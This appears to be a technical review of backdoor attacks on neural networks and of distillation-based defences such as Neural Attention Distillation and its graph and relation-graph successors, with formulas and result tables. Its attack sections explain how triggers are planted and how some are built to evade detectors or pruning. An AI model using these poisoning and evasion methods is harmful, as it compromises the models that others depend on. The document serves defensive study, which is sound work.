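# Removing backdoors from neural networks by teacher-guided fine-tuning, and why the results depend on the attack and the data augmentation

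## Backdoors, fine-tuning and distillation

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes the network give an attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a distortion, a phrase or a style. Without the trigger, the network behaves normally. Teacher-guided fine-tuning is a family of methods for repairing such a network. The defender trains the poisoned network a little further on a small set of trusted examples, called the clean set, while making it imitate a second network, the teacher, in which the backdoor is weaker or absent. This line of work runs from Neural Attention Distillation (NAD; Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) to methods from 2025 and 2026 for images, graphs and text.

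Training a network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model, which gives a dishonest supplier the chance to plant a backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this with a detector of American traffic signs. Their poisoned detector was about as accurate as a clean one on ordinary signs (89.3% against 90.0%), but it classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing a small yellow square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

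### One backdoor from poisoning to use

The recurring example in this literature uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The attacker takes a tenth of the training images, stamps a 3 by 3 checkerboard of grey and white pixels in the bottom right corner of each, and relabels them as class 0, "aeroplane". Somebody then trains a network on the whole training set in the usual way.

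Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its total error over all the images, both poisoned and clean. In a stamped photograph of a frog, only the checkerboard supports the label "aeroplane", and thousands of other pictures have the same checkerboard and label. A rule linking the two reduces the error on all of them at once. The network also learns its proper task from the clean images. To use the backdoor, the attacker stamps the checkerboard on any new picture.

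When Li and colleagues ran this attack on a small network, the network classified every stamped test image as class 0 but still classified 85.65% of ordinary test images correctly. An owner who checks the model on ordinary images will find nothing wrong. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, planting a backdoor for a single target raised the error on ordinary images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

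### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Researchers evaluate a poisoned or repaired model by its attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. The ASR is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's chosen output, so a defender wants it low. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) excludes images of the target class from the ASR, because the model may assign them to that class even if the trigger has no effect.

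Neither the ASR nor the clean accuracy is enough on its own to judge a repair. Suppose a repaired network classifies every image as a frog. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each class, so the ASR is measured on the 9,000 stamped images that aren't aeroplanes. The network classifies none of them as aeroplanes, so the ASR is 0%. But it is right on only the 1,000 real frogs, so its clean accuracy is 10%.

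Milder versions of this happen in practice. After one pass over the clean set, one of Li and colleagues' repaired models had an ASR of 1.36% and a clean accuracy of 47.25%. After five passes, its ASR was 4.21% and its clean accuracy was 81.55%. The one-pass model looks better by ASR alone, even though it misclassified more than half of the clean images.

Even a network with no backdoor will misclassify some stamped images as "aeroplane". If its accuracy is 80% and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this will happen to about 2% of them. Differences between defences at that level are therefore weak evidence of how well each one removed the backdoor.

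### The image attacks that recur

The checkerboard attack is called BadNets, after the paper by Gu and colleagues. The Trojan attack, from 2018, starts with an already trained network. The attacker derives a small square trigger from the network's weights, then retrains part of the network to respond to it. The Blend attack spreads the trigger over the whole image. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) mixed each image with a fixed pattern, either a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise. At a blend ratio of 0.2, each pixel of the result is 0.2 times the pattern plus 0.8 times the original.

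All three change labels, and a person looking through the training set could notice a frog labelled as an aeroplane. A clean-label attack avoids this by altering training inputs but leaving their labels correct, so the attacker can poison only images of the target class. But the network can already recognise an aeroplane by its wings, so it can fit these images without learning the checkerboard. When Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, only stamped the trigger on correctly labelled images, the attack passed 50% success for just one class, even with 25% poisoning. They therefore made the images harder to classify before stamping them, by adding adversarial noise, which is small pixel changes computed to raise another network's error. The images still looked like aeroplanes to a person, but the trigger became easier to learn than the aeroplane's own features.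 Later tables usually list this attack as "CL".

The sinusoidal signal attack (SIG) also leaves the labels of poisoned images unchanged. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) added faint vertical stripes to images of traffic signs, with brightness varying as a sine wave across each image. This required more poisoned images. In their tests on handwritten digits, the attack weakened quickly once they altered less than a fifth of the target class. Refool, introduced in *Reflection Backdoor* by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), uses reflections like those a window pane leaves on a photograph. It draws them from many different pictures, so there is no single fixed pattern to find.

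Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found that the triggers they examined, from corner patches to blended images, left abrupt pixel-to-pixel changes that are rare in natural photographs. A detector trained on these high-frequency traces caught 98.5% of poisoned images. They then designed smooth triggers that lacked the traces. Blurring an old trigger gave a weak attack, so they optimised the pattern while restricting it to low frequencies.

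In an all-to-all attack, which some papers call all-target, the trigger makes the model predict the class after the true one, so it classifies a stamped 3 as a 4 and a stamped 4 as a 5. A defender therefore has no single target class to look for. The ASR measures how often the model predicts the shifted class.

The settings below are Li and colleagues', before any repair. Refool ran on German traffic signs and the rest on CIFAR-10.

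| Attack | Labels changed | Images poisoned | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | yes | 10% | 100% | 85.65% |
| Trojan | yes | 5% | 100% | 81.24% |
| Blend | yes | 10% | 99.97% | 84.95% |
| Clean-label with adversarial noise | no | 8% | 99.21% | 82.43% |
| SIG | no | 8% | 99.91% | 84.36% |
| Refool | no | 8% | 95.16% | 82.38% |

If the 8% figures are shares of the whole training set, the clean-label and SIG attackers were very strong. Each CIFAR-10 class holds a tenth of the images, so these attackers would have altered four-fifths of the target class.

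### What the defender has

The defender has full access to a suspect model's weights and a small set of clean data, equal to a few per cent of the training set. Li and colleagues allow 5%, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, and may not know whether there is a backdoor at all. The defender can therefore measure clean accuracy but not ASR, because measuring ASR requires the trigger. Researchers can report ASR because they planted the backdoors themselves, so a defence that needs ASR to choose its settings is less practical than its published results suggest.

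Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defence and found that nearly 60% propose this kind of after-the-fact defence. They describe the trusted clean set as a standard assumption. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while only about 20% of the papers used the much harder ImageNet-1K, so much of what researchers know about repair comes from very small images.

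### Why ordinary fine-tuning can fail

The obvious way to remove a backdoor is to fine-tune the suspect model on the clean set. This sometimes works, but *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) gave a reason why it often does not. Gu and colleagues had already found units in their traffic-sign network that responded only when the trigger was present. Such units output zero, or close to it, on clean images.

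Training corrects a weight in proportion to that weight's influence on the error. A unit that stays at zero for every clean image doesn't affect the model's answers, so the weights into and out of it get no correction. The weights around a weakly active unit get only small corrections. The poisoned model also classifies most clean images correctly already, so there is little error to correct. Fine-tuning on clean images can therefore leave the backdoor almost unchanged.

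Fine-pruning uses the same observation to defend the network. The defender runs the clean images through the network, records each unit's average activity in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan the image for local patterns), and deletes units, starting with the least active, until accuracy starts to fall. Fine-tuning then recovers the lost accuracy. An attacker who expects this can train the backdoor into the units that are active on clean images and leave idle units as decoys. The first three rows below show the ordinary attacks, and the last three show this "pruning-aware" version.

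| Backdoor | ASR, no defence | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Face, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The traffic-sign results fit the explanation well. Fine-tuning barely reduced the ASR when the backdoor had its own units, but more than halved it when the backdoor shared units with the ordinary task. (The traffic-sign attack counts any wrong answer as a success, which makes its ASR harder to reduce.) The face and speech results fit less well. Fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor whether or not its units were dormant, and it worked slightly less well on the speech backdoor when the units were shared. So dormancy is part of the explanation,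 and how much it matters depends on the network and the trigger. In Li and colleagues' small network, fine-tuning cut the ASR of the checkerboard backdoor from 100% to 17.18%, whereas fine-pruning left it at 99.73%. They suspected that the last layer had too few units to separate clean and backdoor behaviour.

### Data augmentation

With only 2,500 images, fine-tuning can also make the network overfit, which means it memorises the clean set and gets worse on other images. The usual remedy is data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images in ways that either keep the label or mix labels in a known way. Four kinds of augmentation are relevant here.

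Random crop with padding adds a border to the image, typically four black pixels wide, and cuts a picture of the original size from a random position in the result. This shifts the content by a few pixels each time and may leave a black strip along an edge. Horizontal flip mirrors the image left to right, usually half the time. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) introduced cutout, which blanks out a square at a random place so that the network cannot rely on any one part of the picture.

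Mixup, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in *mixup* (2017), blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion. For example, a blend of 70% dog and 30% ship gets the label "0.7 dog, 0.3 ship". The proportion is usually a new random number between 0 and 1 each time. Mixup changes the task more than the other three do, because the network trains on blends. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs a dataset on which minimising the error on the blends does not minimise the error on the original images, but it also proves that this does not happen under mild conditions.

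Attackers also have to account for augmentation, because their victims use it in the original training. Cropping can cut off a trigger in the corner of an image, and flipping moves it to the other side. Turner and colleagues therefore put a copy of the pattern in each corner.

### Distillation, and why a defender might want it

Knowledge distillation began as a way to compress models, because a large network, or a group of networks voting together, may be accurate but too slow to deploy. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) made standard the version in which a small student network learns to reproduce a large teacher's outputs, including the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. For example, an output of "truck, 90%; car, 8%" indicates that trucks look like cars, which the label "truck" alone does not. Later researchers also trained the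 student to match the teacher's internal activity, layer by layer.

The defender uses distillation to repair a model rather than compress one. The student is the poisoned model, often the same size as the teacher. The teacher provides a more detailed training signal than the label does. Once the student correctly classifies an image as "truck", the label provides little further correction, but the student's inner layers may still respond differently from the teacher's, and training can reduce these differences. They can include differences in units that hardly affect the predicted label, provided that clean images activate those units at least slightly.

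Finding a teacher is difficult. A defender who already had a trustworthy, accurate network for the same task would use it instead of repairing the poisoned one. The defender can train a new teacher on the clean set, so that it is never exposed to the backdoor, but when Li and colleagues did this with 5% of CIFAR-10, the teacher's clean accuracy was only 61.21%. The defender can instead fine-tune a copy of the poisoned model and use that as the teacher. The copy keeps most of its accuracy but may also keep part of the backdoor.

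## How Neural Attention Distillation works

In NAD, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the poisoned network and uses it as a teacher to guide a second round of training on the original network, the student. The defender then discards the teacher. Huo and Wolter (2025) describe NAD in *NT-ML* as the first defence to use knowledge distillation against backdoors. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) calls this "knowledge filtering", because the student should keep the ordinary task and lose the backdoor.

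### The procedure

1. Copy the poisoned network.
2. Fine-tune the copy on the clean set in the ordinary way, for about ten epochs (an epoch is one pass over the set). The copy is now the teacher.
3. Freeze the teacher, so that its weights do not change again.
4. Go back to the original poisoned network, which is the student. Run each batch of clean images through both networks and compare their attention maps at several depths.
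5. Adjust the student's weights to reduce its classification errors and, at the same time, the differences between its maps and the teacher's.
6. Keep the student and discard the teacher.

None of these steps uses a triggered image, so the defender does not need to know the trigger or the target class. But the training can therefore affect the backdoor only indirectly, by changing how the network responds to clean images.

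### From activations to an attention map

A convolutional layer turns a picture into a stack of grids, or channels. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern, such as an edge or a texture, appears at each position. An attention map combines the channels into a single grid that shows where the layer responds strongly, whatever the pattern. Attention maps are unrelated to the attention mechanism in transformers.

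Li and colleagues took three ways of collapsing the stack from earlier work on distillation by Zagoruyko and Komodakis. If $F$ is the stack, $C$ the number of channels and $F_i$ the grid for channel $i$, the three attention operators are:

$$A_{\text{sum}}(F)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F_i| \qquad A^{p}_{\text{sum}}(F)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F_i|^{p} \qquad A^{p}_{\text{mean}}(F)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F_i|^{p}$$

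Each operator works position by position. The power $p$ is greater than 1, and Li and colleagues used 2.

Suppose a layer has three channels, with activations of 2, 0 and 0 at the top left of the picture and 1, 1 and 1 at the top right. The plain sum is 2 at the top left and 3 at the top right, while the sum of squares is 4 and 3, which reverses the order. Squaring gives more weight to places where a few units respond strongly. Li and colleagues expected this to widen the contrast between backdoor units and the rest, and they used the sum of squares in their main experiments.

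### Comparing the maps

Their network is a residual network, in which each block of layers computes a change and adds it to the block's own input. The blocks form three groups, and NAD compares the student's map with the teacher's at the end of each group. It first divides each map by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the L2 norm). It then measures the distance between the two results:

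$$L_{\text{NAD}}(F_T,F_S)=\left\lVert \frac{A(F_T)}{\lVert A(F_T)\rVert_2}-\frac{A(F_S)}{\lVert A(F_S)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

Here $F_T$ is the teacher's stack and $F_S$ is the student's, for the same clean image at the same depth.

For example, a grid might have only four positions: top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. If the teacher's squared-sum map is (4, 3, 0, 0) and the student's is (4, 0, 0, 3), both maps have length 5, because 16 + 9 = 25. Dividing each map by its length gives (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6). The difference is (0, 0.6, 0, −0.6), and its length is about 0.85, compared with a maximum of about 1.41 for two maps that do not overlap. Both networks respond equally in the top left, but the teacher also responds in the top right and the student in the bottom right. Training moves the student's map towards the teacher's.

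Dividing each map by its length removes the overall strength of the response. A student map of (8, 6, 0, 0) would be at distance zero from this teacher's map, although every entry is twice as large. The map also omits which channels were active. Two networks can therefore match perfectly by this measure and still have quite different activations.

The total loss adds these distances to the usual classification loss:

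$$L_{\text{total}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L_{\text{CE}}(F_S(x),y)+\beta\sum_{l=1}^{K}L_{\text{NAD}}\big(F_T^{l}(x),F_S^{l}(x)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is the clean set, $x$ an image, $y$ its label, and $K$ the number of groups, here three. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the student gives the correct label a high probability. The distillation weight, $\beta$, sets how much the attention maps contribute to the loss.

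If the student gives the correct label a probability of 80%, the cross-entropy is about 0.22. Suppose that only one group's maps differ, by the 0.85 from the example:

| Beta | Classification term | Distillation term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 849 | 849 |

Setting beta to zero reduces the procedure to ordinary fine-tuning, while setting it to 1,000 makes the label nearly irrelevant in this example. Researchers often set beta in the hundreds or thousands, so the distances in real runs are presumably far smaller than in this example, since the teacher starts as a copy of the student.

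The loss divides each map by its own length, so first dividing the map by the number of channels makes no difference, and the sum and the mean define the same loss. Li and colleagues nevertheless got different results from them. After five epochs against the checkerboard attack, BadNets, the ASR was 6.89% with the plain sum and 12.28% with the plain mean. Since the losses are identical, that gap probably reflects random variation between runs or some detail of the code. The squared versions ended closer together, at 4.21% for the sum and 4.60% for the mean. Squaring may well help, since both squared versions beat both plain ones, but the evidence is weak because identical losses can give results more than five points apart.

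### The 2021 recipe and result

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the student on the 5% clean set for ten epochs, in batches of 64 images. For CIFAR-10 that is about 40 weight updates per epoch, or 400 in all. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after every two epochs, to 0.00001 for the last two, so most of the change to the weights happened early. The optimizer was stochastic gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0001.

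Every batch also went through random crop, horizontal flip and cutout, which masked one 9 by 9 square, about 8% of a CIFAR-10 image. The fine-tuning baseline used the same augmentations. The augmentations themselves affect the result, as a later section discusses.

The averages over the six attacks were:

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.04% | 83.50% |
| Fine-tuning | 37.36% | 80.61% |
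| Fine-pruning | 67.00% | 80.50% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 25.59% | 79.81% |
| NAD | 7.22% | 80.83% |

Mode connectivity repair uses the clean set to train a path of networks between two endpoint networks, then picks one from that path. It came second, but Li and colleagues found that it took much longer to converge. NAD had the lowest ASR and the smallest loss of clean accuracy, 2.66 points.

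These results date from 2021 and come from one small network, with beta set separately for each attack. The average covers a wide range, from 2.52% for the striped SIG trigger to 19.63% for the Trojan attack. Small differences are weak evidence, because Li and colleagues report ASRs of 4.77%, 3.81% and 4.21% for NAD against BadNets in different parts of the paper.

The student ended up with much less of the backdoor than its teacher probably had. Li and colleagues made the teachers in nearly the same way as the fine-tuning baseline, so the baseline's 37.36% is a rough guide to how much of the backdoor the teachers kept. They argue that the two effects accumulate. Fine-tuning first weakens the trigger's effect in the teacher and strengthens the teacher's response to ordinary content. The student is then fine-tuned too, while also being trained to match the teacher's improved attention maps.

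Other researchers could not always use the recipe unchanged. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) reports that a starting learning rate of 0.1 in the distillation step sharply reduced clean accuracy, and that lowering the rate afterwards hardly restored it. Its version of NAD starts at 0.0001, uses a different optimiser, and distils for 20 epochs.

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) tested the rate in the step that produces the teacher. The network was ResNet-18, a larger residual network, with a BadNets backdoor learned from CIFAR-10:

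| Starting learning rate | Teacher's clean accuracy | Teacher's ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32.64% | 5.12% |
| 0.01 | 90.70% | 15.66% |
| 0.001 | 94.91% | 100% |

The highest rate ruined the network, and the lowest left the backdoor intact. A defender who can measure only clean accuracy would probably choose the lowest rate, because it gives the most accurate teacher.

### Why NAD matches maps instead of raw activations

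The student could instead match the teacher's activations channel by channel. When Li and colleagues tried this against BadNets, the ASR stayed at 98.44%, while matching attention maps lowered it to 3.81%. Clean accuracy was similar, at 82.66% with raw activations and 81.85% with attention maps.

Li and colleagues give several reasons for matching attention maps instead of the full stack of channels. A trigger may affect many channels a little, and a map adds these effects together. A map also contains far fewer numbers than the full stack (the last group in their network has 64 channels), so it is easier to match. Most importantly, they argue that a map combines the activity of backdoor units and ordinary ones, so it allows corrections to reach backdoor units that are dormant on clean images and that fine-tuning alone barely changes.

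The formula they recommend does not support this. In a squared-sum map, a unit with activation $a$ contributes $a^2$. A small change in $a$ changes the map by $2a$ times as much, and the correction to the unit is scaled by the same factor. A silent unit, with an activation of 0, therefore receives no correction, and a quiet unit with an activation of 0.1 receives a tenth of the correction that a unit with an activation of 1 receives at the same position.

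The plain sum would be better suited to correcting weakly active units, because it passes the same size of correction to every active unit at a position. If correcting these units were the main reason NAD works, the plain sum should outperform the sum of squares, but it did slightly worse in Li and colleagues' comparison.

A weaker version of the claim holds. If a backdoor unit is slightly active on a clean image and its activity already equals the teacher's, matching raw activations won't correct it. Matching attention maps still can if the total activity at that position differs from the teacher's, because the map doesn't distinguish between channels.

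Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, also question whether matching a teacher can remove a backdoor that stays dormant on clean inputs. They applied NAD to poisoned encoders, which are networks that turn images into general-purpose features for other people's classifiers. The attack success rate fell from about 99% to 6.44% on traffic signs, but only to 51.71% on photographs of house numbers. They suggest that dormancy is one reason for NAD's limited effect, because it makes the backdoor hard to align.

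Raw matching left the ASR at 98.44%, while ordinary fine-tuning, with no teacher, cut the ASR of the same backdoor to 17.18%. Raw matching therefore seems to have prevented the improvement that fine-tuning alone would have brought. A likely reason is that the teacher began as a copy of the student, so the two networks' channels are still very similar on clean images. Forcing the student to match every channel keeps it close to where it started, with its backdoor. An attention map fixes only the pattern of totals across channels, so the individual channels can still change.

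The value of beta may have made this worse. Raw activations and normalised maps are on different scales, so a beta that suits one may be much too strong for the other, and Li and colleagues do not say what value they used for raw activations. They also compared the two on only one attack and one network. In a broader test of six losses on encoders, Han and colleagues again found attention-based losses best. Maps seem to be the better choice, but the 95-point gap comes from a single comparison and may not be typical.

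Li and colleagues also show the attention maps for an image stamped with the trigger. Before repair, the maps at all three depths concentrate on the trigger. After NAD, the deepest map shows almost no response in the corner containing the trigger. This is good evidence that the repaired network ignores the trigger, but it does not explain how the repair works, because training compared the student and teacher only on clean images.

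### Overfitting to the teacher

The teacher may keep part of the backdoor, so the student should not imitate it too closely. Li and colleagues ran NAD for 20 epochs against BadNets and the clean-label attack, and found that the student eventually overfitted to its partly repaired teacher. To prevent this, they used early stopping, ending training once accuracy on held-out clean images had stopped improving noticeably for a few epochs. This happened at about the fifth epoch in their runs.

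A run against BadNets with squared-sum maps shows the usual course:

| Epoch | Learning rate | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.36% | 47.25% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9.81% | 77.91% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.12% | 81.12% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5.80% | 80.83% |
| 5 | 0.001 | 4.21% | 81.55% |

The large early updates disrupt the network, and clean accuracy collapses. It recovers over the next two epochs and then levels off. Between the second and third epochs, when the learning rate first falls, accuracy rises and the attack success rate drops by almost half.

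Early stopping is practical for the defender because it requires only clean accuracy. But clean accuracy doesn't show whether a backdoor is coming back. Early stopping works if accuracy levels off before the student starts to copy the teacher's faults, and Li and colleagues' evidence for that order comes from two attacks. The defender also has to hold back images from an already small clean set to measure accuracy.

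Repeating the whole distillation does not help either. After five rounds against BadNets, the ASR was no lower than after one, and in some cases it rose by about 2%. Li and colleagues suspected that further rounds make the network focus on the trigger again.

### Choosing beta

Beta is the hardest setting to choose. If it is too low, NAD differs little from fine-tuning, and if it is too high, training gives too little weight to the labels. At a beta of 50,000, Li and colleagues' repaired network lost more than half of its clean accuracy.

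The main NAD experiments used a separately chosen beta for each attack. Tests on a harder version of BadNets, with the trigger in the centre of the picture, used twice as large a beta against the full-strength trigger as against fainter ones. A real defender does not know the attack or the brightness of the trigger, and so could not choose beta this way. The 7.22% average is therefore closer to what NAD can achieve with a well-chosen beta than to what a defender should expect.

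The same objection applies to many defences. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) argues that tuning a defence on known poisoned models is a "supervised defense" scenario, whereas in practice a defender knows almost nothing about the attack.

Li and colleagues suggest that a defender keep raising beta until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level. This rule avoids the objection because it requires no knowledge of the attack. However, it depends on their claim that a larger beta always makes the network more robust, and on the backdoor disappearing before clean accuracy falls too far.

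Later experiments contradict the claim that a larger beta always helps. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, raising beta from 500 to 1,000 against one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 increased the ASR from 52.50% to 57.63%. The ASR fell to 9.99% at a beta of 2,000, so the general trend was downwards, but a defender who tested only the first two values would have seen the opposite. The paper chose the beta for NAD that gave the highest value of clean accuracy minus ASR, and measuring the ASR again requires the trigger.

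The useful range of beta also varies widely by dataset. The same paper searched values between 500 and 5,000 for CIFAR-10, between 5,000 and 10,000 for a subset of ImageNet, and between 10 and 70 for photographs of faces. On the faces, a beta of 60 against BadNets gave a clean accuracy of 87.29% and an ASR of 9.49%.

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) tested NAD on faces from the same collection, with the same type of network, but tried no beta below 500. Its best clean accuracy against BadNets was 56.1%, down from 91.7% before repair. The search probably missed the useful range of beta, though the learning rates may also have differed. The BackdoorBench benchmark's version of NAD, *defense.nad*, has a separate beta for each of three layers and a setting for the power $p$.

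The 2023 paper also lists clean accuracy and ASR for eight values of beta, from 500 to 10,000, which is enough to try out Li and colleagues' rule. The table below shows the results if a defender raises beta step by step and keeps the last value before clean accuracy falls below a chosen floor. The floor is 95% for German traffic signs and 85% for CIFAR-10, where the poisoned networks started at about 94%. Two of the attacks are new here. WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, and the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image.

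| Attack | CIFAR-10: beta | Clean accuracy | ASR | Traffic signs: beta | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1,500 | 88.2% | 4.6% | 1,500 | 96.5% | 0% |
| Blend | 1,500 | 85.8% | 3.4% | 2,500 | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| WaNet | 1,000 | 87.5% | 11.8% | 2,500 | 96.5% | 47.1% |
| Input-aware | 1,000 | 85.8% | 8.3% | 1,500 | 95.9% | 0.7% |
| Refool | 2,000 | 86.2% | 3.6% | 2,000 | 95.5% | 1.4% |
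| Clean-label | 500 | 86.4% | 9.5% | none | – | – |

On CIFAR-10 the rule works fairly well if the defender is willing to lose six to nine points of accuracy. With a stricter accuracy floor of 89%, it would do worse, leaving Blend at 17.2% and WaNet at 21.8%, and no tested value would be acceptable for the input-aware or clean-label attacks.

The rule is unreliable on traffic signs. It removes three of the backdoors almost completely. Against the clean-label attack, every tested beta reduced accuracy to below 6%, a failure the defender would notice. The Blend result is more dangerous, because the repaired network classifies 96.2% of ordinary signs correctly while its backdoor still works 99.1% of the time. Lowering the accuracy floor to 90% would allow a beta of 5,000, which leaves an ASR of 62.4%. A beta of 7,500 reduces the ASR to 1.2%, but clean accuracy falls to 55.7%.

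## Other signals the student can learn from the teacher

NAD compares the student's and teacher's attention maps one depth at a time. Later methods train the student to match something else, such as the relations between layers or the teacher's output probabilities. Some also replace the teacher, because a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network may keep part of the backdoor.

### Relations between attention maps

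Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that NAD does not account for how a network's attention changes from one depth to the next. Their method, ARGD, builds a small graph for each image, in which each node is the attention map at one depth (an "order", in their terms). An edge joins every pair of nodes, and its weight is the distance between the two maps after they are scaled to the same size. As in NAD, the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network.

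The student minimises the usual classification loss plus three terms. The node term is NAD's distance, averaged over the depths. The edge term compares the two networks' edge weights:

$$L_{\text{edge}}=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(E_T^{ij}-E_S^{ij}\big)^2,\qquad E^{ij}=\lVert A^i-A^j\rVert_2$$

Here $A^i$ is the map at depth $i$, $k$ is the number of maps, and $T$ and $S$ mark the teacher and student. The embedding term compares every student map with every teacher map, and learned weights set how much each pair counts.

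The edge term can capture differences that the node term misses, even though two networks with identical maps also have identical edges. The node term uses NAD's distance, which ignores the overall strength of a map, but the published edge formula depends on that strength. Suppose the teacher's maps at two depths are (4, 3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0, 3), which are 4.24 apart. If every entry in the student's maps is twice as large, the node term is zero, but the student's maps are 8.49 apart and the edge term is 18.

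Xia and colleagues tested ARGD on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, 5% clean data and the same small network that Li and colleagues had used. The averages show what each term added:

| Training | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.53% | 81.66% |
| Fine-tuning | 6.29% | 79.31% |
| Node term only (NAD) | 5.70% | 79.04% |
| Node and edge terms | 3.03% | 79.88% |
| All three terms | 2.41% | 80.38% |

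The edge term produced most of the gain. The paper's headline 94.85% reduction in ASR is relative to NAD's result against the Blend attack, where the ASR fell from 2.33% with NAD to 0.12%. Fine-tuning alone removed most of these backdoors, but it had not done so in Li and colleagues' tests. Xia and colleagues gave their fine-tuning baseline ten extra epochs, which may explain part of the difference.

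With only 1% clean data, NAD's clean accuracy fell to 64.06%, while ARGD kept 76.57% and had a lower ASR (3.58% against 6.38%). But ordinary fine-tuning kept 76.04%, so the accuracy gap comes more from NAD's drop than from an advantage specific to ARGD.

### Attention maps for graph networks

Graph neural networks can classify graphs, such as molecules or social networks. They update each node's features by combining them with those of its neighbours. An attacker can add a small subgraph as the trigger. Image-style attention maps do not apply here because a graph has no rows and columns.

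Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, introduced GraphNAD, which gives each node $v$ a single attention value:

$$A_v=\frac{d_v}{d_{\max}}\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F_{i,v}|^{p}$$

$F_{i,v}$ is the node's activation in channel $i$, $d_v$ is its number of neighbours, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of neighbours in the graph. If the best-connected node has four neighbours, a node with one neighbour gets a quarter of the weight. Training matches the student's maps to those of a fine-tuned teacher. Another term matches how activations change between each pair of layers, because the maps alone provide limited information when clean data are scarce.

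The defender had clean graphs equal to 3% of the dataset. Across four datasets and three attacks, GraphNAD reduced ASRs from 43–100% to 0.49–3.48%. Clean accuracy fell by 5.71 points in the worst case and rose in a few others. Some of these percentages are based on very few graphs. On PROTEINS, which has 1,113 graphs, the reported ASRs are multiples of about 1.5%, which suggests that the test used only 67 or 68 triggered graphs and that an ASR of 1.47% means one successful attack.

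The main comparison left out NAD-style distillation, but a preliminary test included distillation with unprocessed activations. Against one attack on PROTEINS, that method left an ASR of 20.95% with 20% clean data, while GraphNAD reached 1.49% with 3% clean data. In an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, the ASR was 38.66% with neither new term, 10.31% with the layer relations alone, 3.61% with the attention maps alone and 0.62% with both. Clean accuracy was 97.5% with both terms and about 90% in the other three cases.

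GraphNAD also provides better evidence for squaring activations than Li and colleagues' comparison did. ASR was lower with $p = 2$ than with $p = 1$ in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and dataset, although most of the differences were small.

The researchers then designed an attack against GraphNAD itself, training the trigger so that the poisoned model's attention resembled a clean model's. GraphNAD still reduced the ASR to 7.86% or less. But clean accuracy fell by 10 points on PROTEINS and 12 on another dataset, which is more than the minimal loss the paper describes.

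### Output probabilities without the label

Huo and Wolter's NT-ML starts from an untrusted training set rather than a finished model. The defender controls the training and has a small clean set. NT-ML is named after its two main stages, non-target label training and mutual learning.

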